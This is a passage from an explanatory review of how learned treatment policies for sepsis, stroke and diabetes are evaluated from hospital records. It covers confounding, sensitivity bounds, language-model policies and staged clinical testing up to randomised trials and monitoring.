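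They calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. For a common outcome such as death in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, which here is 0.90. Its inverse is R = 1.11, and the *E-value* is

R + √( R(R − 1) ) = 1.46

An unrecorded variable could therefore account for the whole association if it changed the likelihood of both agreement with the rule and death by a factor of about 1.46, in the right directions. The same formula gives only about 1.27 at the weaker end of the interval, 0.91. Variables with effects that strong are easy to imagine in intensive care.

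Two further tests checked for associations that should not exist. The first tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and the second tested whether an arbitrary rule, "start two hours after shock begins", predicted mortality. Neither found a clear association. These tests can catch some errors in the analysis, but the first would miss the most worrying one, confounding by how sick patients are, because sicker patients die more often in odd- and even-numbered blocks alike.

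Some findings also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included no effect. With two-hour steps, or equal weights for the five parts of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. Agreement was also associated with 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support. The drug may protect the kidneys, but such a large effect from the timing of one drug suggests that the comparison also picks up differences between patients.

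The records also contain little direct evidence of what happens when doctors follow the whole rule. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 of them, only 338 of whom received it in the hour the rule chose. A trial of the rule would therefore treat thousands of patients differently than doctors in these hospitals did.

### Rewards from discharge summaries

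OVISS rewarded a mixture of survival, blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose, while the AI Clinician rewarded survival alone. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the reward from sepsis patients' discharge summaries. A language model read the summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). The researchers trained a reward function to rank patients in the same order. To check the model's scores, three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves.

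Tan and colleagues took 25,370 intensive-care stays, trained policies on 80% of them and tested the policies on the rest, changing the reward but not the learning algorithm. Policies trained with the new reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that under rewards based on outcomes alone. The new reward can distinguish between a survivor who goes home well and one who goes home with lasting organ damage. But clinicians who write discharge summaries already know how the patient did, and may describe the same treatment more favourably when the patient recovered. A reward learned from these summaries can absorb that bias, and an evaluation that uses the same reward will not reveal it.

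### A language model that can be evaluated

A language model that writes its advice as free text doesn't give a probability for each treatment, so importance sampling can't assess it. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, restrict the model's output to two digits, one for the vasopressor level and one for the fluid level. They train it to imitate doctors and compute its exact probability for each of the 25 combinations. At each decision, the system draws eight candidates from this distribution, and a separate network trained on patient outcomes makes two estimates of each one's value. The system discards candidates whose two estimates disagree strongly, unless that would discard all eight, and picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated value. A second language model explains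 the choice afterwards and can't change it.

The selection step has an exact formula. If F(a) is the probability that one draw ranks no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it ranks strictly lower, the system chooses a with probability

F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

If the imitation model gives the top-ranked action a 10% chance, the system chooses it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The system can make any action at most eight times as likely as it is under the imitation model. This limit compounds over successive decisions, so for a sequence of ten it is 8¹⁰, or about a billion times.

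On 500 held-out patients, the system had an estimated value of 0.881 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. If discounting is ignored, 0.881 corresponds to a death rate of about 6%, compared with 15.2% in the records. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the system.

Pei and colleagues also publish diagnostics, which are much less favourable. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for about two thirds of the total weight. The analysis capped 47% of the importance ratios, although removing the cap barely changed the estimate. The interval looks narrow partly because the bootstrap kept the fitted models fixed and so left out any error in them. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker support than it seems, because the main, doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q predictions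 as the other method.

The problem also affects policies that aren't language models. The main estimator gave a random policy a value of −1.5, which is below the worst possible score. It gave a small network trained only to copy the doctors a value of −0.48, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.90, although a faithful copy should score about the same as the doctors. Small differences between the copy and the estimate of the doctors' policy had multiplied over each patient's stay. Pei and colleagues also cite an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

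They used a stricter design for 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. They considered only the vasopressor dose and mixed each policy with an estimate of the doctors' habits until no patient in a validation set had more than a tenth of the weight. The estimated advantage over doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients and the action space also differed, so the mixing may not be the only reason for the smaller advantage. But the result illustrates a trade-off in all such studies, because researchers can evaluate a policy precisely from records only if it stays close to what doctors already do, which leaves less room to improve on their decisions.

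### The most that records can establish

A retrospective study can give a hospital good reason to reject a policy without a trial, for example if its recommendations change with the random seed or it withholds treatment from the sickest patients. Researchers can also test an evaluation method without a trial, by running it on policies whose rank is already known, such as giving no treatment, choosing at random or copying the doctors. If the method ranks any of these clearly too high or too low, its results for a new policy deserve little trust. This test takes almost no effort, and both the no-drug result and the copied policy's score of −0.48 would have failed it.

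At best, a favourable result shows that a fully specified rule would have done better than past care for patients like those in the records. Even that conclusion assumes that the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices, which a study cannot confirm from its own data. It also requires correctly aligned data, an effective sample size in the hundreds or more, and results that hold up under reasonable changes to the reward and the time step. OVISS comes closer to meeting these requirements than the AI Clinician did, but its association with mortality did not hold up under all such changes.

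A result from hospital records can still justify a trial and help to design it. OVISS provides a specific comparison to test, between usual care and starting a second drug earlier, at a lower norepinephrine dose. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the OVISS rule at the bedside. The AI Clinician's creators also asked for prospective evaluation, and researchers have since tested their system on live cases.

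## When the records hide why an action was chosen

*Confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor, such as how frail a patient looks, influences both the action and the outcome. An analyst can then mistake a difference between patients for a difference between treatments.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose a ward treats equal numbers of mild and severe cases of an illness with drug X or drug Y. The drugs work equally well, and 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients survive on either one. Doctors can see how ill each patient is. They give X to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, and Y to the rest. The records leave out severity. For 1,000 patients:

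| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 400 (360 survive) | 100 (90 survive) |
| Severe patients | 100 (50 survive) | 400 (200 survive) |
| All patients | 500 (410 survive) | 500 (290 survive) |
| Recorded survival | 82% | 58% |

X appears to be 24 points better, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. With 100,000 patients the margin shrinks to about half a point, but the estimate stays at 24 and the true difference is still zero. The margin reflects only how much the estimate would vary between samples, so it excludes the error that occurs in every sample because doctors give X mainly to patients with mild cases.

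The same pattern can make the better drug look worse. If Y's survival rate were five points higher than X's in both groups, X would still look far better overall, at 82% against 63%. Switching everyone to X would then lower survival from 72.5% to 70%.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a large observational study of women's health in which those who took hormone replacement therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. A parallel randomised trial found more heart disease among the treated women, and researchers stopped that part early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well.

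### What the records would have to contain

Most of the methods described so far assume no unobserved confounding, meaning that the records contain every shared cause of the action and the outcome. More precisely, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be independent of how each patient would fare under each treatment. If the ward recorded severity, an analyst could compare patients of the same severity, and the difference between the drugs would disappear.

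The ward can't test this assumption on its own data, because no record shows how a patient given X would have done on Y. The totals for the two drugs would fit equally well if all patients were alike and X really did save 82%. As with drug C, two different situations produce the same records, although here both drugs have plenty of data.

The assumption must hold at every decision in a sequence. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, think it almost always fails when people made the decisions, since clinicians also rely on what they see and on conversations with patients. Their toy example shows how small biases compound. In it, half of all patients will recover and half won't, whatever anyone does. At each decision, doctors give treatment 1 to 59% of those who will recover and 41% of the others. After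 one decision, 59% of patients on treatment 1 recover. After ten, 97% of those who received it every time recover. An evaluation of "always give treatment 1" will therefore approach 97% as records accumulate, although the policy's true value is 50%.

### Why pessimism and reweighting don't repair it

With 500 patients on each drug, the Hoeffding penalty lowers both estimates by about 5.5 points, so a pessimistic learner still ranks X first. The usual worst-case calculation assumes there is no hidden cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats thin coverage and confounding as separate problems that need different remedies. Zhao likewise warns that conservative algorithms "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

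Importance weighting fails because the analyst has the wrong probabilities. Doctors gave X to half of all patients, so an analyst who can't see severity gives every patient on X a weight of 2 and estimates 82% survival. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for mild patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for severe ones:

(360 × 1.25 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = 70%

A doubly robust estimate doesn't help either, because its outcome model learns the same 82% from the same patients. Several estimators can therefore give very similar results and all be wrong.

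### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* readmits the worlds with a hidden cause, up to a stated strength. Kallus and Zhou use a model that limits how far hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

1/Γ ≤ (odds given the records and the hidden factor) / (odds given the records alone) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1 there is no confounding. On the ward, the odds of receiving X are 1 overall, 4 for mild patients and 1/4 for severe ones, so the true Γ is 4.

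The analyst then computes the worst case for each Γ. On the ward, 90 patients died on X. For patients who would die on X, the odds of having received Y rather than X are at most Γ, so the Y group contains at most 90Γ of them. If everyone took X, at most 90(1 + Γ) of the 1,000 patients would die.

| Γ | Worst-case survival if everyone takes X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 2.33 | 70% |
| 4 | 55% |

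The records show directly that current practice saves 70%, so X stops beating it at Γ = 2.33. Namkoong and colleagues call this break-even factor the *design sensitivity*. If doctors on the ward say that unrecorded signs of illness could easily change the odds fourfold, the hospital shouldn't act on X's apparent advantage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation when the range of possible values is narrow, but an analyst can always make the range narrow by picking a small enough Γ.

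Kallus and Zhou build this calculation into a learning algorithm that looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline. The algorithm can always keep the baseline, for an improvement of zero, so it never has to accept a policy that might do worse. If the user sets Γ high enough, the learned policy matches or beats the baseline, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as records accumulate. The guarantee also requires every kind of patient to have had a real chance of each treatment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) defines a similar worst-case gain over any chosen baseline. This gain depends only on the patients whom the new policy and the baseline would treat differently.

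Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that Kallus and Zhou's bound is looser than necessary. That bound limits each patient's weight separately, to between 1.25 and 5 on the ward at Γ = 4. Giving 1.25 to all 410 survivors on X and 5 to all 90 who died puts survival at 53%. But those weights add up to 962.5, when they should add up to 1,000, the total number of patients. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the tightest valid bound, which here is 55%. This raises the break-even factor from 1.95 to 2.33. A loose bound is safe, but using one means rejecting some improvements that the data support.

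### Trying it on the hormone data

Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study of hormone therapy and tested them on 13,594 from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, which represented its other benefits and which they set at different sizes. With a moderate bonus, policies from standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better at some values of Γ. When the bonus was large enough for treatment to help almost everyone, the robust policies were too cautious and did worse than the standard ones. The test is unusually informative because the trial provides an independent check on the policies, although part of the outcome was artificial.

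For a hospital without such a trial, Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing Γ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by no more than about 20%, though age had a larger effect. Kallus and Zhou estimated that a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 would do no harm if unrecorded variables changed the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.2.

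But a factor of 1.2 moves a 50% chance of treatment only to between 45% and 55%, whereas severity on the ward moves it to 20% or 80%. The recorded variables give a scale for comparison, but they can't rule out an unrecorded variable with a stronger effect. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions, which is probably the best available check.

### Hidden factors in repeated decisions

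If a hidden factor can affect every decision, worst-case bounds soon become too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that it affects only one decision, at a known time. In sepsis treatment, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition might delay the first antibiotics, but the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

They tested this in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient, comparing a policy that starts with antibiotics with one that doesn't. The hidden factor had a strength of 5. Their method confirmed the advantage of antibiotics for assumed strengths up to 5.6, while a simpler bound that rescales every weighted result confirmed it only up to 1.75. They measure strength by comparing two patients with identical records, while Kallus and Zhou compare a patient with the average for that record. The ward's hidden severity has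 a strength of 16 on the first scale and 4 on the second, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

In a second simulation, which modelled communication therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation favoured the worse of two plans. The new bounds showed that a hidden factor of 2 could explain its apparent advantage. These results are useful for short treatments with one doubtful decision, but they don't cover a policy that adjusts doses every few hours while doctors keep reacting to how the patient looks.

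Other methods allow for confounding at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes one that subtracts the worst-case effect of a hidden factor each time the value calculation moves back a step. The subtraction is like the penalty in pessimistic value iteration, but more data won't make it vanish. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) instead limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of each next state, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Both methods require someone to specify how much influence the hidden factor can have.

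### An apparent gain in a stroke registry

An apparent improvement can also collapse even when the records include the obvious measure of illness. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. A policy used 421 recorded features to choose among six treatment options, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. Most options were combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, which lower cholesterol. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6, where 6 means death.

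Rhee tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 versions of the reward, though not every combination. Across about 450 training runs, the learners' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. This agrees with Tang and Wiens's finding in simulation that a learner's own estimates are unreliable. Importance sampling was not a usable alternative because its effective sample size was only about 94 patients.

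With a common reward, none of the five families showed a gain over doctors. Rhee then studied conservative Q-learning under other rewards, some of which adjusted for prognosis. For these, a program predicted each patient's outcome from 743 baseline features, excluding treatment, and the reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
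|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome, adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration both adjusted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, adjusted for prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 here, so even a gain of 0.0101 is only about 0.06 of a point. Rhee concludes that the raw outcome mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival, and that the evaluation wrongly counted this as a benefit of treatment. Rhee calls this error *reward-embedded confounding*.

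The results show that the gain was fragile, but they don't establish that explanation. A forecast based only on a patient's condition on arrival is the same whichever policy treats the patient. Subtracting it lowers the value of both policies equally and can't change the true difference between them. The gain must therefore have shrunk because of errors in the estimates, retraining the policy on the new reward, or other changes to the reward, such as the removal of separate terms for death and for very good recovery.

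Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, and argues that a result can pass this test for unrecorded causes and still be misleading. But the calculation divides the gain by its standard error before converting it to a risk ratio, so the E-value rises as the estimate gets more precise, even if the bias stays the same. This repeats the mistake of treating precision as protection against confounding. The E-value is 18, 36 or 302 depending on whether the 15 evaluation runs count as three, five or 15 independent results.

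The study's most practical product is a six-step checklist:

1. Report fitted Q evaluation, and don't rely on the learner's own estimates alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result.
4. Repeat the evaluation with prognosis removed from the reward.
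5. Compare the result with a causal analysis that doesn't use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the pattern holds across subgroups.

The fourth step is most informative when the analyst holds the policy and the rest of the reward fixed, because any large change then points to a problem with the estimate. For the fifth step, Rhee estimated the effect of statins with a separate method. Adjusting for prognosis cut the apparent benefit by 75%, leaving a clinically small one. Rhee also applied the checklist to three prominent papers, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none reported the first step or the last three. The checklist comes from one registry and still needs testing elsewhere.

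### What a released dataset must keep

A hospital can create a hidden cause itself by removing or merging details before it shares its records. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an exact condition for a single decision, assuming that the original records contain every shared cause. Outside researchers can determine the new policy's value only if the importance weight

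π(a|h) / b(a|h)

is the same, for each action a, across all the full patient histories h that the release merges into one record.

The ratio for "always give X" on the ward is 1.25 for mild patients and 5 for severe ones, so the hospital can't leave out severity. If doctors had given X to half of each group, both ratios would be 2 and the hospital could safely leave it out. Every ratio for current practice is 1, so an analyst can find its 70% survival rate without knowing who was severely ill.

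Suppose outside researchers have records of 1,000 patients, half with mild illness and half with severe illness. They know that doctors gave X to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, but can't tell which patients were which. If 410 of the 500 patients given X survived, X could have saved all the mild patients who received it and 10% of the severe ones, or 77.5% of the mild patients and all the severe ones. Survival if everyone received X could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 89%. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

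Lee and colleagues prove that the hospital can publish a label grouping patients by these ratios instead of publishing everything. But the ratios depend on the new policy, so a dataset prepared for one policy may be useless for another, and the hospital must know in advance which policies or comparisons researchers want to evaluate.

The evaluation used 24 tasks built from a video-recommendation dataset that contains nearly every user's response to every video. When the new method chose up to 64 categories to add to each released record, the range of possible differences between policies narrowed by a median of 93%. Categories based on general user features or chosen at random narrowed it by 26–30%. Grouping users by what the candidate policies would do worked about as well as the new method, so a data owner may not need the more elaborate algorithm.

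Recording the right summary can matter more than recording finer detail. In data from HeartSteps, a project that sends people suggestions to be more active, Lee and colleagues asked whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, a threshold that a later version of the project used. After they grouped the minute-by-minute counts into five-minute blocks, they couldn't answer the question for about 6.6% of 6,590 time points. With 30-minute blocks, the share was between 33% and 51%, depending on where the blocks began. Adding back the 40-minute total let them answer it for every time point.

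## Prospective studies and gradual introduction

Even complete hospital records describe care that doctors gave without the policy's advice. Researchers cannot use them to learn how staff would react to that advice, whether the right measurements would reach the policy in time, or what would happen to patients who took drug C. A *prospective study* can supply this evidence because researchers fix the plan first and then collect data on new cases.

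Systems that perform well on past data sometimes make outcomes worse in use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alert for sudden kidney injury that did well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes in real-world use.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs. Researchers can complete the first four using existing records and expert advice: formulating the problem, checking that the data can support the comparison, estimating the policy's value, and testing how sensitive the estimate is to plausible changes. The fifth rung is a prospective study, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. A higher rung doesn't replace a lower one. For example, a large trial that measures only length of stay won't show that a policy sends patients home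 too early.

Zhao also argues that "uncertainty should govern the scope of deployment". The further a policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested. The principle is sensible, but the ladder comes from a narrative review. It doesn't specify how much evidence justifies how much exposure, so a hospital has to work that out for each policy.

The last two rungs cover several stages:

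| Stage | Who decides the treatment | Doubt it can remove | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Doctors, who don't see the advice | Whether the policy works on live data | What its advice would do to patients |
| Advice that doctors may reject | Doctors, who see the advice | How staff respond | Whether patients do better than without it |
| Limited rollout | The policy, for a few patients or situations | Whether it causes severe and frequent harm | Whether it is slightly better or worse |
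| Randomised trial | The policy for one group, doctors for the other | Whether it improves the average outcome | Rare harms, other hospitals, later years |
| Monitoring | The policy, with a way back | Whether the results last | What caused a change, if no comparison group remains |

### Running silently

A silent trial adds almost no risk for patients and can reveal faults that don't show up in archived data. For example, the archive may list a blood test under 8 a.m., when it was taken, even though the result doesn't reach the live system until 10. The policy then has to choose the 8 a.m. dose without that result. A silent trial would also expose a policy trained on measurements taken after the decision.

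The trial also measures how often the policy disagrees with the doctors, but not who is right. If the policy recommends C and the doctor gives A, the trial records only the patient's outcome under A.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy with the disputed retrospective results, has been through some of this preparation. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the system. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The plan was to run the system in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts and later show its recommendations to clinicians.

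The study's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of 15 participants. The researchers planned to measure how often the necessary data were available, how long the system took to respond and how often it failed. Senior intensive-care doctors would write down their preferred doses before and after seeing the system's recommendations. They would also rate each recommendation on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

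According to the entry for the follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*, the team showed batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty doctors. This protects patients from untested advice, but the doctors don't face the interruptions and time pressure of a ward.

### Advice that a doctor can reject

Doctors may follow, change, delay or ignore the learned policy's advice, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the policy and the doctor. Zhao calls this combination a joint human–AI policy. If doctors accept only the recommendations they would have made anyway, even a policy that looked excellent before deployment will not change patients' treatment.

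Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested how well doctors catch bad advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six sepsis cases and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and two of the six each physician saw were dangerous, with extreme over- or underdosing. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe doses, they said they would stop the dose or asked for a senior opinion.

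Suppose a real system made 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 were unsafe. At these rates, doctors would let through about three of the 20 and block about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Review by a doctor therefore removes most of the danger, but also much of any benefit. The rates might well be different on a real ward, because a third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Doctors who have seen hundreds of sound recommendations in a row may pay less attention to the next one.

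XP2 was designed to study this reaction at real bedsides. The AI Clinician would run in real time on dedicated computers in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would say whether each dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. One copy of the *AI Clinician XP2* entry lists the study as not yet recruiting. Another lists its status as unknown, with a planned end date of June 2023 and no update since February of that year. Neither XP1 nor XP2 appears to have published results.

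Even if results were available, studies of this size couldn't show whether the system saves lives. The forecast in the XP1 entry is a 10% relative reduction in mortality, far less than the halving implied by the 2018 estimate from records. If 20% of patients die under current care, a trial needs about 12,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%, compared with about 400 for a fall to 10%. Imperial College London describes XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial.

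### Starting with a few patients

A small rollout can catch a disastrous policy before it harms many patients, but it will often miss one that is only somewhat worse. Suppose the first ward gives drug B to 20 more patients and pauses if eight or more of them die. If B saves only 50% of patients, the ward will pause 87% of the time, after about six more deaths than with A. If B saves 80%, as A does, the ward will pause by mistake only 3% of the time. But if B saves 70%, the ward will pause only 23% of the time.

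The most complete example of a staged introduction is RL-DITR, an insulin policy that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to build a model of how blood glucose responds to treatment. They then trained the policy by simulating treatment with this model, and also trained it to imitate the doctors' doses so that its own would stay within a reasonable range.

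Wang and colleagues first compared the policy with 15 doctors on 226 past insulin dosing decisions. The policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then reviewed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, 16 patients received insulin under its guidance for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

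The trial is useful evidence that the policy can run in a hospital without obvious harm, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the policy caused the improvement. Patients with poorly controlled diabetes usually improve in hospital, where they eat standard meals and doctors adjust their insulin every day. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals.

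Another way to limit a rollout is to restrict the situations in which the policy acts. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, learned from 36,570 hospital stays. The policy sorts patients into 60 states. It defers to doctors in 36 of them, recommends their usual choice in 22, and clearly departs from that choice in only two. Using only past records, the study estimated that the policy would lower mortality among the affected patients from 3.8% to 2.2%.

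Such a narrow policy is much easier to test. A trial confined to the affected patients would need about 3,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the affected patients made up a tenth of all patients, a trial that included everyone would need roughly 200 times as many people, because the policy would not affect the other nine-tenths.

### What a randomised trial adds

In the ward where doctors gave drug X mainly to mild cases, a randomised trial would give it to similar shares of mild and severe patients, and X's apparent 24-point advantage would disappear.

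At least one policy learned from records has passed such a trial. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to two groups. In one, the iNCDSS system recommended daily insulin doses and doctors reviewed each dose. In the other, endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0).

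Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the system *noninferior* if the lower end of this interval was above −6 points, a loss of about 86 minutes a day. The lower end was a loss of about 39 minutes, so the system passed. This test has the same form as safe policy improvement. The senior doctors are the baseline, time in range is the value, 6 points is the margin, and the chance of wrongly passing a system that falls short by the full margin is about 2.5%. But the researchers measured the value directly, so they did not need importance weights or an assumption about hidden causes.

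*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier pilot of iNCDSS in 23 patients, without a comparison group. Typical daily glucose fell sharply, from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, when patients received the system's doses, but in the later trial the system's advantage over senior doctors was small enough to be due to chance.

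iNCDSS is a modest departure from existing practice. Chen and colleagues trained it by ordinary supervised learning to predict the doses in 3,275 patients' records, and its predictions were typically within about 1.3 units of the real doses. It didn't search for doses with better outcomes, so the danger of picking overrated actions hardly arises. Doctors adopted 752 of its 760 recommendations in the trial, perhaps because most were close to what they would have prescribed. The result therefore supports a system that imitates good doctors, under their supervision, and says much less about a policy designed to outperform them.

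Rare harms also remain possible. No patient in either group had a glucose level below 40 mg/dL, but the iNCDSS group had only 75 patients, so the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The patients were in specialist wards, and the trial excluded those with severe infections or planned surgery, whose glucose is harder to control.

More recent evidence hasn't changed this picture much. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including the iNCDSS trial. They judged the systems safe and about as effective as conventional care, but described the trials as small and short; one had six participants. The systems ranged from dose calculators to automated insulin pumps, so a good result for one is weak evidence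 about another. No randomised trial of RL-DITR appears to have followed the 16-patient study.

For sepsis, researchers have begun to randomise early vasopressin, which OVISS, the policy for starting the drug, would choose more often than doctors do. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic plans to enrol 300 patients with septic shock, according to Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*. Software in the health record will assign them to early vasopressin or to the usual timing. The main aim is to test whether the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different times, according to MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients*. The study, which is recruiting, doesn't test the OVISS rule itself, but it will provide data missing from the OVISS records: outcomes for patients whose early treatment didn't depend on a doctor's impression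 of them. The OVISS team plans to try its model in clinical settings before expanding nationally, HospiMedica reported in *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025).

### Monitoring and a way back

A policy that passed its trial may stop working when patients, staff or treatments change. Zhao recommends tracking the actions it takes, outcomes overall and by subgroup, how often doctors override it, and the quality of the incoming data. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the previous practice or a new prospective study. Someone must have the authority to make that decision, and the previous practice must still be available.

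Outcomes alone are hard to interpret. If survival falls from 85% to 80% after launch, the policy may have got worse, or the ward may have admitted sicker patients. The hospital could tell these apart by continuing to assign a random tenth of patients to the old treatment. But on a ward with 1,000 patients a year, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the hospital could detect only a large decline within the year. Keeping patients on the old treatment is also hard to justify once the new one has proved better. Without this group, however, the records soon cover only the treatments the policy chooses.

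Official approval doesn't replace prospective studies. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues note that even systems that only give advice may need rigorous testing and audits by notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe. Yet *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI applications approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 9% included a prospective study for monitoring after launch and fewer than 2% came with detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy. A hospital that buys an approved system may therefore have to find out for itself whether patients benefit.

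*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* presents a policy, learned from a European patient registry, for treating a common stomach infection. The policy's developers warn against using it to treat new patients because it is still under development and is not certified.

### The cost of waiting

Existing practice also harms people. If drug B really saves 90% of patients, a ward that treats 1,000 patients a year loses about 100 more of them each year by staying with drug A. In the XP1 entry, Imperial College London estimates that the AI Clinician could save over 1,000 lives a year in the UK. If that is right, not using it has led to many avoidable deaths since 2018. Waiting also produces no evidence about a treatment that nobody gives, so a hospital that demands full confidence before first use will never use C, even if it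 is a cure.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) describes the same circular problem in intensive care. Some evidence of effectiveness may be needed to justify testing a system on patients, but such evidence is usually unavailable early on. The paper proposes a "clinician Turing test" for a system that advises on patients on ventilators. In a Turing test, judges try to distinguish a machine's answers from a person's. Passing would show that the system's advice resembles a clinician's, which is a reasonable condition for starting a supervised trial. It wouldn't show that the advice is better, and a policy that discovered a better treatment might fail because its advice differed from a clinician's.

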